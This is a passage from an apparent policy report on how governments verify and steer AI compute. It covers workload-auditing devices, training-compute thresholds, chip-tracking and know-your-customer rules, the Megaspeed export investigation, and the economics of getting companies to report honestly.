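- confirming that the declared workloads are described accurately
- confirming that those workloads comply with the rules
- showing that the cluster ran no undeclared workloads
- showing that there are no undeclared chips elsewhere

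They concentrate on the third. Their proposed device would sit on a data centre's connections to the outside world and compute a hash of everything that passed through. A hash is a short digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data. The auditor would receive only the hashes, while the operator kept the data. The auditor could later pick some hashes and require the operator to send the matching data to a secure facility, which would check it without showing the auditor its contents.

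The auditor would not need to check everything. If a fraction *p* of the records were false and the auditor sampled *k* at random, the chance of finding at least one false record would be:

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

If one record in a thousand were false, an auditor who made 3,200 checks would have a 96% chance of catching at least one false record. The number of checks needed doesn't depend on how much traffic the data centre handles, so the approach could work for very large clusters. If only one record in ten thousand were false, however, the auditor would need about 32,000 checks to have the same chance.

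All this is still a design. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. They intend the method for existing data centres with around 100,000 AI chips or more, but it assumes that someone also physically monitors the building. They leave it to others to repeat computations, check whether the results match, and decide whether a computation was legal. The device is meant to stop the results of undeclared work from leaving the building unnoticed, but would not directly prevent the work.

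An audit of one site also does not cover undeclared chips in another building, so even a perfect audit is of little use if the operator has a second site that nobody knows about. A register would help with this problem, but even a perfect one would not show what jobs the chips were running.

Other researchers have proposed monitors inside the chips or tamper-proof enclosures around them. Cankaya and colleagues avoid using any processor that both sides must trust, partly because a 2026 survey by Ilhan and colleagues found that no single method of checking a chip's design and manufacture gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. This makes their design more realistic for rival governments, though it still requires physical monitoring.

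Ansari's methods for verifying inference include reading the reasoning that some models write out before they answer, a method with no equivalent in hardware. This could show something about what a model is trying to do, which a count of operations can't. Ansari's second rater judged this method and one other less ready than Ansari did. Monitoring individual requests also raises a privacy problem because it can expose what people ask a model, whereas a report on a training run mostly concerns the developer.

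### How well compute indicates capability

At best, a government could use the four kinds of data to learn exactly how much computing a developer did. Whether it could then tell how capable the resulting model is depends on how the developer used that computing.

Epoch concluded in 2025 that OpenAI's GPT-5 had probably taken less training compute than GPT-4.5, released several months earlier, even though GPT-5 was more capable on most tasks. Epoch attributed this to OpenAI putting more effort into the later stages of training, on a smaller underlying model. A regulator who ranked the two models by training compute would probably have put them in the wrong order. OpenAI published neither figure, so this is an outside estimate, but it is evidence that more compute does not always mean a more capable model.

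Much of that later training is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and developers adjust it to make successful attempts more likely. The growth of reinforcement learning does not have to undermine a threshold if the law counts the compute it uses, as SB 53 explicitly does. Counting is less straightforward than for the first stage of training, however, because the model has to generate huge numbers of attempts, which is technically inference. A rule needs to specify whether those operations count towards the total.

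Inference after release is harder to account for in a training threshold. Ansari suggests that an ability which takes 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10²⁴ in one that spends more compute on each answer. The second model would be below all the main thresholds in the table. These figures are illustrative, but it is well established that using more compute per answer can reduce the training compute an ability requires. Developers can also add tools and memory that let a modest model carry out long tasks, or compress the abilities of a large model into one that runs on a personal computer.

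Ansari concludes that "training compute determines capability" is false at the frontier. Taken literally, the claim is false, and the GPT-5 estimate supports him. But a reporting threshold can still be useful if it catches most of the models worth examining without catching too many others, and regulators still have good reason to look at a company that uses 10²⁶ operations to train a general-purpose model. Ansari accepts this more limited use of compute as a first screen. Sara Hooker, whom he cites, is more sceptical. She argues that the relationship between compute and risk is unstable and that more compute doesn't always bring more risk. If she is right, regulators could keep revising a threshold and still miss the models worth examining.

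Recent American policy has moved towards measuring capability directly. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed in June 2026, provides for a classified test of models' cyber abilities to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government up to 30 days to examine a new model before they release it to other trusted partners. The scheme avoids using compute as a proxy, but it is voluntary, and the Congressional Research Service warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part. Officials can't test a model they have no access to or have never heard of. They could at least learn from data on a developer's clusters that it had the means to train one.

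## How far do governments depend on chipmakers and cloud companies for information?

Governments depend on companies for most of what they know about individual AI chips once the chips leave the factory. Companies make the first record when a reseller finds a new buyer or a cloud provider opens an account, because no official is present. Each company has good information about its own part of the supply chain but poor information about the rest.

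| Layer | What it knows | What it may not know |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricator | How many wafers (the silicon discs that it cuts into chips) it processed for each designer | Who ends up with the chips |
| Chip designer | Its first buyers and their billing addresses | Later owners and later moves |
| Reseller or server maker | The next buyer and the delivery address | Whether that buyer keeps the chips |
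| Data-centre operator | The building's location, its tenants and the power they draw | Who uses a tenant's machines |
| Compute provider | Its customers, the chips each one rents and for how many hours | Who controls a customer, and what that customer rents elsewhere |

### Where the chain of knowledge breaks

A chip designer's records often cover only its direct customers, and their billing addresses can mislead officials about where the chips are. Singapore was Nvidia's second-largest market by billing address in the financial year before April 2025, at just under $24 billion. According to NBC Los Angeles' *Nvidia says it follows export laws ‘to the letter'*, Nvidia said that the buyers were often subsidiaries of American customers and that the goods went elsewhere, including to the United States and Taiwan, but not to China.

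Shell companies, which exist mainly on paper, hide the buyer. A real business can also reappear under another name. After the United States restricted the Chinese server maker Sugon in 2019, its leaders formed a new company, Nettrix, with Sugon's technology and customer base. TechRepublic's *China's AI Ambitions Curbed as US Cracks Down on Military-Linked Tech Firms* reports that Washington blacklisted Nettrix in 2025. A seller that only checks buyers' names against a blacklist will miss such cases.

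Colocation data-centre operators rent out space, power and cooling to tenants who bring their own machines. These operators, too, may know little about who ultimately uses the computing power, according to Royce Tan, an analyst quoted in the Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). Tan also says that confidentiality agreements bind most data-centre operators in Malaysia.

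A developer that owns its cluster knows exactly what its chips are doing, but no separate cloud company has records that could contradict its account. Some of the largest AI developers own their clusters.

### What a cloud company can see without reading its customers' data

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account of the cloud companies' position and proposes four roles for compute providers. A securer protects models and data from theft. A record keeper stores information about customers and how they use the machines. A verifier checks customers' claims, for instance by finding out whether a customer who reports training several small models is really training one large one. An enforcer restricts or cuts off access.

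Providers already keep detailed records and suspend accounts, so Heim and colleagues rate both as highly feasible. They think that current security can stop most opportunistic thieves but not hackers backed by a state. Verification depends on the kind of data:

| Data | Do providers already collect it? | Could a customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Customer details, such as names, billing addresses and internet addresses | Yes | Much of it |
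| Billing data: which chips, and for how many hours | Yes | With great difficulty, or not at all |
| Cluster data, such as power use and traffic between machines | Yes | Partly, by altering the job, probably at a cost in speed |
| Data on each machine, such as how busy its chips are | Some do | Partly, at a similar cost |
| The customer's code and training data | No, by design | Providers can't normally inspect it |

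Heim and colleagues drew on providers' privacy policies and on interviews, including six with commercial providers between October 2023 and February 2024, so their account is partly the industry's description of itself. By that account, a provider can be surer of how much computing a customer bought than of who the customer is.

Billing data can also settle some questions by itself. Suppose a customer rents 5,000 H100s for 90 days, or 10.8 million chip-hours. In 8-bit arithmetic, at a peak speed that no real job sustains, each chip could do about 7.1 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, so the total could not exceed:

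10.8 million × 7.1 × 10¹⁸ ≈ 7.7 × 10²⁵ operations

The customer can't have completed a training run of 10²⁶ operations on those machines, but it could have completed one above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. At 16-bit precision and 40% utilisation, the chips would have done about 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations. The bill doesn't show whether these went into one training run, a dozen smaller ones or three months of answering users' questions.

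To tell these apart, a provider would have to classify the workload. Large training runs are recognisable because they keep tens of thousands of chips almost constantly busy, with regular patterns of traffic between the chips and little communication with the internet. In one experiment that Heim and colleagues cite, software trained on measurements from individual machines identified with 95% accuracy which of ten kinds of AI model was running.

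They give three reasons for caution. The researchers ran most of the jobs themselves, so the data were tidier than a real provider's. They tested few hardware configurations. An error rate of 5% may also be too high if each false alarm means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. None of the jobs came from customers trying to disguise their work, and disguised jobs would be harder to classify. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers ask large customers to declare what they are doing, compare the declaration with the automated result and investigate the doubtful cases.

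Providers would also have to compare records to notice a customer that had split its work among several of them. Heim and colleagues want the same duties to apply when developers use their own clusters. That would close a legal gap, but those developers would still be keeping records on themselves.

### Know-your-customer rules

Banks must establish who their clients are before handling large sums. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed a similar duty for companies that rent out large amounts of compute. At the time, US cloud companies did not have to verify a customer's identity before giving it access to advanced chips, and a Chinese company that couldn't buy an H100 could rent one.

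The proposal has four parts. The government would set a threshold in total operations and revise it as training methods improve. Providers can calculate a customer's total from the chip-hours they already bill. They would verify customers above the threshold, look for fraud, keep records and report any customer that matched a government description of high risk. The Commerce Department would build up the staff to run the scheme. The United States would persuade other countries to adopt matching rules, because customers could otherwise move to a provider abroad.

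Egan and Heim prefer this to a blanket ban on cloud access for Chinese companies. A provider can see how much a customer uses and cut it off at any time, while an exported chip is hard to get back. The approach depends heavily on how thorough the identity check is, because a well-funded buyer can present a real company with real directors. Heim and colleagues therefore point to the "enhanced due diligence" that banks apply to risky clients, which can include commissioning an intelligence report on a company's ultimate owners.

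In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required US cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities and report those customers' large training runs. It was still a proposal a year later, when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which had called for the training-run reports. The identity checks were also based on a January 2021 order, which he left in place.

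The export rule of November 2026 provides another way to get some of the same information. According to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*, the rule's limit on remote access applies when the supplier knows that a data centre will exceed it, so the supplier has to know something about its customer's customers. Nvidia had already written similar terms into its contracts, which require its cloud partners to provide some customer information and to limit their Chinese business to 49% of the services they offer, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*.

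### When the seller holds the evidence: Megaspeed

Chip designers earn money from every sale and cloud companies from every chip-hour, while checking a customer carefully costs money and may lose that customer. The sums involved can be large. The Tom's Hardware article *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that C4ADS, a non-profit research group, linked $4.6 billion of hardware purchases to Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. The US government has been investigating whether Megaspeed diverted Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

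Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* summarises a joint statement that the Commerce and Justice departments published on 17 November 2026. According to the statement, Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, after its own monitoring detected suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. Also in June, American agents and Singaporean officers inspected Megaspeed's premises and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over the criminal side of the investigation, but the statement announced no charges.

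On 23 November BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies to its Entity List, so they need a licence to obtain American goods. The official reason was a "significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved in the diversion" of advanced chips, which again is not a finding of smuggling (Eastland and Diaz, *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe*). One of the seven is a Singapore unit of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, which has denied ever diverting restricted chips.

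The government came to suspect Megaspeed through its own monitoring, but at least four months after opening the case, it went to Nvidia to learn what the company had bought. Responding to the main allegation, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has since said that Nvidia studied Megaspeed's deployments of its chips and "counted every one". He may be right, but Nvidia sold the chips, and an outsider would need the investigators' figures to check its count. Even an accurate count would not show who had used the chips. Chinese companies could have rented them remotely, and BIS had earlier advised that its rules did not cover computing supplied as a service.

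The conflict of interest in this case may have been personal as well as commercial. Jensen Huang resigned in November after admitting to an affair with Alice Huang, and returned as chief executive less than two weeks later. News organisations have reported that US officials suspect Alice Huang of spying for China. China calls the accusation groundless, and the attorney general said investigators had not reached a conclusion, according to MeriTalk, citing CNN. The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that Democratic lawmakers are looking into whether Nvidia influenced the Commerce Department's investigation. None of this shows that Nvidia withheld or falsified records, but it does explain why members of Congress want evidence from other sources.

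Governments can also fail to share information with each other. Singapore's authorities said they had "received limited information or assistance" from their American counterparts in Singapore's 2025 investigation.

### Customs records and Malaysia's disclosure duty

Customs records can confirm that someone declared a shipment of chips at a border on a given date in a given company's name, but not who used the chips afterwards. They also don't help with shipments that the sender mislabelled or never declared. C4ADS examined transactions from 2022 to 2025 and identified only $13.4 million worth of Nvidia chips moving along the region's trade routes, far less than the purchases it linked to Megaspeed alone. Trade records can't show whether smuggling is rarer than officials believe or whether the records miss most of it.

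Malaysia, where Megaspeed has a subsidiary called Speedmatrix, had less information than this. Since July 2025 it has required permits for American AI chips to leave the country, but it requires no licence to bring them in, and data centres don't have to disclose their users. "We do not even know who is importing these chips," the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told Parliament on 1 December 2026. The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs* reports that he had asked Washington for a list of the importers.

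The lack of information also affected Malaysia's response to the allegations. On 12 November Johari said the government had no plans to investigate Speedmatrix. By 18 November, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, Malaysia was investigating it, though Johari said he had not yet received evidence of illegal re-exports and wanted to see shipping manifests first.

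Johari has announced plans for a law requiring data centres to disclose their electricity use and the number of GPUs they import. The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026) reports that he also wants to know which operators and large cloud companies are behind each site. It also reports that 55 of Malaysia's 117 approved data-centre projects are running. The government expects to put a data-centre bill to Parliament in 2027.

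An operator's declared chip count and its site's metered power use would be more useful together than either figure alone. Suppose an operator declares 10,000 imported H100s. At 1.2 to 1.6 kilowatts each, including supporting equipment, they would draw 12 to 16 megawatts at full load. If the site's meter shows a steady 6 megawatts, no more than about 5,000 can be running at full load. The others may be idle, broken, uninstalled or gone, and an official would have good reason to visit.

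Metered power use is a better figure for governments to request than the power a company has booked, because the two can be very different. In April 2026, Megaspeed's landlord in Malaysia ended the company's contract and gave its 68.4 megawatts to another customer. That is enough power for 43,000 to 57,000 H100s, but the contract doesn't show how many were ever there.

Power data alone can confirm only an upper limit on the number of chips in use. A reading that matches an operator's declared chips is weak evidence that they are there, since other machines use electricity too. The problem is worse under the Malaysian plan, which covers only GPUs subject to US export controls. An operator could send its controlled chips abroad and replace them with uncontrolled ones that use the same amount of electricity. Johari has not said whether operators must give models and serial numbers or whether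 officials will inspect sites. Serial numbers would do more to reveal such a swap than more precise electricity readings.

Governments can use satellite images without anyone's cooperation. The images alone can confirm that a building exists, how large it is and when construction finished, though they can't show what is inside. They may also reveal a site that nobody declared.

### Inspections

Only an inspection can directly confirm that particular chips are in a particular place. If 5% of a site's chips were missing, an inspector who looked for 60 randomly chosen serial numbers would have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip. But the inspector would need a list of the serial numbers that should be there, and the obvious source is the manufacturer. An inspection also shows only what is at the site that day. If it was announced, the site's operator could borrow chips beforehand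 or move them afterwards, so surprise visits are more useful than scheduled ones.

Inspectors also have to know where to go, and informants could tell them. Informants might even know who is behind a shell company. A bill that the US Senate passed in May 2026 would pay whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the fines collected because of their information. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* reports that BIS would have to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report. The bill then went to the House of Representatives.

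### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

A location check measures how long a chip takes to reply to a message from a server at a known place. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives within two milliseconds means the chip is at most 200 kilometres away. A chip in mainland China, more than 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, could not reply to a server there in less than 20 milliseconds. Slow networks can only make a chip seem farther away than it is.

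This holds only if the reply comes from that chip, so the chip needs a secret key that nobody can copy to another machine. Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia's monitoring software, can cryptographically confirm a chip's identity for Nvidia's two newest generations, but not for the generation that includes the H100, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). A successful check would confirm roughly where a chip is at that moment, but not who is using it. A chip that stopped replying might have been stolen or just switched off.

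Governments have depended on Nvidia even to learn whether chip tracking is practical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called mandatory tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the tracking bill, says Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could do it. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) notes that nobody put this in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

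Less than three weeks after Foster's account appeared, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States, meaning cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, to install Fleet Intelligence. Until then participation had mostly been voluntary, and Jacobs had pointed out in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that a smuggler could decline. The Business Times' *Nvidia to expand national security, export control compliance* says the software covers over 100,000 chips, about as many as one very large training cluster. Nvidia gave no starting date and, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, disclosed no penalties for refusing. The software sends its data to Nvidia's cloud service, so the government may get better information while remaining just as dependent on Nvidia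 for it.

The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require some form of checking for advanced AI chips sent abroad. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026. In early December the last senator whose consent it needed agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the defence bill still had to pass, so the Act was not yet law.

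The committee's version of the Chip Security Act gave the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism". Rehman (2026), who claims no legal expertise, quotes the text in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* to show that periodic on-site audits would qualify, even if announced in advance. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) adds that the committee's bill did not make location tracking compulsory and would accept some of the companies' existing security practices. Newsroom America lists company attestations among the permitted methods. Surprise audits by Commerce's own inspectors would give it evidence to compare with a seller's records, while attestations would mostly give it more statements from the companies it already relies on.

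## Will companies report honestly if a report can bring restrictions?

Companies supply much of what governments know about AI compute, and a company that expects its report to lead to a delay, a licence condition or a ban has a reason to leave things out. How strong that reason is depends on how much the restrictions would harm the company, how likely the regulator is to discover an omission, and what happens to the company if it does.

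### A simple model

The numbers here are invented, and serve only to show how the quantities relate. Suppose a truthful report leads to restrictions that cost a company an amount R. If the company says nothing, the regulator discovers the truth with probability p, imposes the same restrictions and adds a fine F. Silence then costs p(R + F) on average, so an honest report costs no more than silence when:

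R ≤ p(R + F), which is the same as F ≥ R(1 − p)/p

Suppose R is $500 million, which might be what a company would lose by holding back a major product for a few months. If the regulator has a 20% chance of discovering the omission, the fine must be at least $2 billion. Raising that chance to 80% cuts the minimum fine to $125 million, a sixteenth as much.

If the law caps the fine at $10 million, then by the same formula the regulator would need a detection rate of about 98% to make honest reporting more profitable than misreporting, which no inspectorate is likely to achieve.

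The model assumes that the company is risk-neutral, meaning it cares only about average costs. It also assumes that the company loses no reputation if caught, that restrictions are certain once the regulator knows, and that the regulator finds out early enough for them to matter. A lower fine would be enough to make a company that dislikes risk report, and damage to its reputation would add to the fine's effect. The table relaxes the last two assumptions one at a time.

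| Smallest fine that makes reporting pay (R = $500 million) | p = 0.2 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrictions always follow | $2 billion | $500 million | $125 million |
| Restrictions follow in half of cases, reported or discovered | $1 billion | $250 million | $62.5 million |
| Discovery comes too late for restrictions to cost anything | $2.5 billion | $1 billion | $625 million |

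Late discovery is the most worrying case for AI. A ban on a training run has little effect on the developer once the run is over, so a company that finishes before the regulator finds out faces only the fine. Even with an 80% detection rate, that fine has to be five times as large as in the basic model.

Most current reporting laws lead to paperwork and safety duties, not bans, so R is probably much smaller today than in this example. But companies also have to guess what a later government might do with the information they report now.

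### The theory of self-reporting

Long before anyone proposed reports on training runs, *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) described a way to encourage offenders to confess. It added self-reporting to the standard model of law enforcement, in which an authority catches only some offenders. Those who confess pay a fine about equal to what they would pay on average if they stayed silent.

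Suppose a company that breaks a rule has a 20% chance of paying a $100 million fine, for an average cost of $20 million. The authority offers a guaranteed penalty of slightly under $20 million to any company that confesses. Confessing is now cheaper than staying silent, but breaking the rule still costs almost as much as before, so deterrence hardly changes. Kaplow and Shavell point out that the authority gains by not having to detect those who confess, and offenders gain by swapping an uncertain penalty for a certain one. That certainty is worth less to a large company whose shareholders already spread their risks.

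The authority must still look for offenders, because companies confess only if staying silent is risky. It must also be free to adjust the penalty for companies that confess. This is easy with a fine but much harder with a safety measure, because a regulator that considers a training run dangerous can't offer the developer a partial ban in return for reporting it.

If the fine is F and the detection rate is p, companies will report honestly only when the resulting restriction costs them no more than pF/(1 − p). With a $500 million fine and a 20% detection rate, that limit is $125 million. To impose a more expensive restriction and still get honest reports, a regulator has to raise the fine or the detection rate.

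Another difference is that Kaplow and Shavell had harmful acts in mind, while most large training runs are lawful. A developer faces no penalty for a lawful run, so the offer of a reduced penalty gives it no reason to report.

### What companies do at other thresholds

In France, a company that reaches 50 employees must set up a works council and a profit-sharing scheme, among other duties. Tax returns show far more companies with 49 employees than with 50. In *Firm size distortions and the productivity distribution*, Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) treated this pattern as companies actually limiting their size in response to the rules, and estimated that the rules cost the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labour.

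Some of these companies may have under-reported their headcount rather than stayed small. Companies state their own headcount on their tax returns, and they also file payroll records for every employee. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, recalculated headcounts from the payroll records using the tax form's definition, and the spike at 49 employees disappeared. In data from 2002 to 2015, the share of companies declaring too few employees jumped at the threshold from about 50% to about 70%.

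About half of companies declared too few employees even when they had no threshold to avoid, so much of the mismatch may be carelessness. But carelessness doesn't explain as easily why under-reporting by one employee became more common at 50 employees, by two at 51, and so on, always leaving the declared figure at 49.

Under-reporting also seems to have helped companies avoid works councils. The share of companies with a works council, or trying to elect one, rose from around 25% to 60% when the *declared* headcount passed 49. Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022), in *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, found no such dependence on the more accurate headcount. They explain that the legal definition was too complicated for employees and unions to calculate the figure themselves, and that a false declaration on the tax form carried no penalty in practice.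 The same employers gave much more accurate figures in their payroll records, where each wrong line could bring a fine.

Spanish companies under-reported their revenue just to avoid closer scrutiny. Between 1995 and 2007, a special tax unit with more auditors per taxpayer monitored companies that reported over €6 million in annual revenue. Taxes and filing procedures were the same above and below this threshold. In *Under the Radar*, Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez (2015) compared the number of companies just below the threshold with the number expected without the unit. They estimate that companies near the threshold reduced their reported revenue by €94,000 on average, or about 1.6%, and that those deliberately staying below it reduced theirs by €276,000 to €520,000, or 4.6% to 8.7%.

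Some of these companies might really have sold less. To test this, Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez compared companies' reported spending on materials and wages on either side of the line. If companies below the line had only cut production, both should have been a larger share of revenue just above it. The wage share did rise, but the materials share fell sharply. This is consistent with companies below the line exaggerating their material costs and hiding some of their wages and sales.

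Manufacturers and wholesalers, which sell mostly to other businesses that keep their own records, responded most strongly. Restaurants and shops responded less. Extra auditors were apparently a greater threat where they could check a firm's reports against its customers' records.

### How far this carries over to compute

The two studies make it hard to believe that AI companies would report accurately just because the law required it. But if developers understated their training compute by the same 4.6% to 8.7% as the Spanish companies that stayed below the line, only runs of up to about 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations could be passed off as below a threshold of 10²⁶. A developer that had used five times the threshold would have to hide 80% of its operations, which would be much riskier.

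The real figure could be higher, because the accounting rules for revenue are settled, while developers and regulators can still disagree about which operations count as training. A company might get below a threshold by interpreting the definition in its own favor, without saying anything plainly false, or by training a smaller model. As in France, a regulator with only the reports couldn't tell which the company had done.

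A regulator would also struggle to spot the problem statistically. French and Spanish researchers had enough companies to see a spike, but BIS expected at most fifteen to exceed its proposed thresholds, which is too few to show a pattern. With so few companies, though, officials could question each one.

Leniency schemes offer evidence about companies that have already broken a rule. The best-known schemes are for cartels, groups of companies that secretly fix prices. In 1993 the US Justice Department made immunity automatic for the first cartel member to confess, provided that no investigation had begun. Nathan Miller studied two decades of American cartel cases in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (2009) and found that discoveries rose soon after the change and later fell below their original level. We would expect this pattern if confessions first exposed existing cartels and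 then discouraged new ones, but the evidence is indirect because nobody can count the cartels that stayed hidden.

I would expect a weaker effect on AI developers.

Cartel members confess partly because they fear another member will confess first. A developer hiding a training run has no rival company conspiring with it, but its employees and cloud provider may know about the run. Rewards for whistleblowers, like those in the Senate's chip-smuggling bill, could create some of the same pressure to report.

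### Leaks, thefts and races

A company may also withhold information because it doesn't trust the government to keep it secret. Sastry and colleagues list leaks of strategic and commercial information among the risks of compute governance. The proposed American reports would have covered training plans for the next six months, which would be useful to a competitor. According to Askenazy and colleagues, some French companies would rather pay a fine than make their accounts public.

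The risk of a leak raises the fine the regulator needs. If a company sees a 5% chance that its report will leak, and a leak would cost it $1 billion, reporting becomes $50 million more expensive on average. With a 20% detection rate, the necessary fine in the basic model rises by five times that amount, from $2 billion to $2.25 billion.

Storing the reports creates a security risk. If one agency holds every developer's plans, security measures and list of who possesses the model weights, a foreign intelligence service could steal them all by breaching that agency. Developers can't reduce this risk by improving their own network security. The agency can reduce it by collecting less information and deleting it sooner, but it would then have fewer records to check later reports against.

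Accurate information can make things worse even when the right people have it. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) model two states racing to build a powerful and dangerous technology. Each state has a fixed research capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a state down, so its performance is its capability minus its safety level. The winner then uses the technology. If the winner's safety level is *s*, the chance of a disaster that harms both states equally is 1 − *s*.

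Performance doesn't settle the race completely, because research involves luck. A state's chance of winning is:

1 / (1 + e^(−*m* × lead))

The lead is the difference in performance, and *m* measures how strongly it affects the chance of winning. When *m* is 0, the chance is 50% regardless of the lead. A lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance when *m* is 6 and more than 99% when *m* is 50.

If two states learn each other's capability, both may sacrifice safety to get ahead when they are close. When the gap is large, the leader can be careful without losing its lead, and the laggard has little to gain from taking risks. In the extreme case where the better performer always wins, the leader's safety equals the gap in capability divided by "enmity", a number from 0 to 1 for how much a state loses when its rival wins safely. With enmity at 0.9, a gap of 0.9 lets the leader choose full safety, but a gap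 of 0.09 reduces its safety to 0.1 and raises the chance of disaster to 90%.

Which effect is stronger overall depends on *m*. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with enmity at 0.9 and capabilities ranging from 0 to 1.44, public information is safer than private information when *m* is below about 6 and more dangerous when *m* is above that.

They illustrate both effects with Cold War history. The Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik in October 1957, and the United States, which was close behind, hurried its own satellite into orbit within four months. In the missile race, the problem was secrecy. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built up its arsenal quickly. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and learned that the Soviet Union had four. These cases make the mechanism plausible, but they don't test the model because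 they were chosen to illustrate it.

When a report is confidential, the regulator learns about a developer but the developer's rivals do not, so the result applies mainly when a government publishes the information, shares it abroad or loses it to spies. Publication looks safer if the leader is well ahead or if luck matters a great deal, while the case for secrecy is stronger when the rivals are close and a small lead would decide the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues admit that decisiveness is hard to measure, which limits the model's use as a guide. The model also concerns states, which have no authority above them. It leaves out the option of requiring both competitors to meet a minimum level of safety, which is open to a government that regulates two competing companies.

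### Remedies and their prices

Heavier penalties for not reporting are the most direct remedy. The French payroll records suggest that penalties can help, although employers also had to file those records through certified software, which made mistakes and manipulation harder. But a $2 billion fine would bankrupt many developers, and a fine larger than a company can pay deters it no more than one that takes everything it has. Very large fines are also hard to justify for an honest counting error. If the definition of training compute is unclear, cautious companies will report everything that might qualify, and officials will have to sort out the important runs.

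Checking reports against suppliers' records raises the chance of detection instead. A regulator could compare a developer's reported operations with its cloud bills, or with chip sales and electricity use if it owns its cluster. In the basic model, raising detection from 20% to 80% deters misreporting as much as increasing the fine from $125 million to $2 billion. The Spanish results are consistent with this, since auditors and paper trails seem to deter evasion most when a government has both.

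But someone has to compare the reports with the other records. France's statistics office considered the declared headcounts so unreliable that from 2008 it replaced them, mostly with figures from payroll records. The authorities still didn't use those records directly to enforce the duties that begin at 50 employees. Cross-checks also require suppliers to hand over information about their customers, including the many who have done nothing wrong.

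When regulators check one figure more closely, companies can misreport another. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez cite research by Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal in Ecuador, where companies whose revenue came under better monitoring exaggerated their costs instead. If a regulator checked only chip-hours, companies might report those accurately but report less accurately what they used the chips for.

A government can also reduce R by limiting how officials may use a report. It could promise, for example, not to use reports in tax or competition cases, or not to base any restriction on a report alone. The second promise removes most of the reason to hide a training run, but officials who learn of a dangerous run might then have to find independent evidence before they could act. Companies would also have to believe that the promise would outlast the government that made it. President Trump's revocation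 of Executive Order 14110 eased reporting requirements, but it also showed how quickly a new administration can change the terms.

A safe harbour is narrower. It protects a company from punishment if it meets certain conditions, such as correcting a false report before an investigation begins. The restrictions on the training run would still apply, so the regulator gives up only the fine. If a company can wait until an investigation is about to begin and still escape the fine, it loses nothing by staying silent until then. A deadline solves that problem but excludes companies that discover their mistakes after it has passed.

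Exemptions reward companies for reporting, as BIS's Validated End-User programme did for approved data centres. Suppose an exemption is worth $300 million and only companies that report can get it. With a 20% detection rate, the fine needed in the basic model falls from $2 billion to $500 million.

Offering companies exemptions in return for reports works only if the government controls something they want, and each exemption gives up some of that control. The companies with the most to hide may never apply. Those that do apply have a reason to keep filing reports, but also to leave out anything that could lose them the exemption.

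## How do governments steer compute towards research, safety and defence against AI misuse?

Governments can steer compute by offering it as well as by withholding it. A government that wants more medical research or stronger defences against hackers can give computing time to people who do that work and couldn't otherwise afford it. It can build a public supercomputer and allocate time on it, provide vouchers or credits for commercial cloud services, or pay a private operator to reserve part of its capacity. It can also attach conditions to a subsidy, such as a requirement to publish the resulting model.

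These instruments give the government different amounts of control. Officials who run a public machine can see which projects use it and pause individual ones. A researcher with a voucher chooses the provider, and the government may see little more than the bill.

### How an applicant gets time

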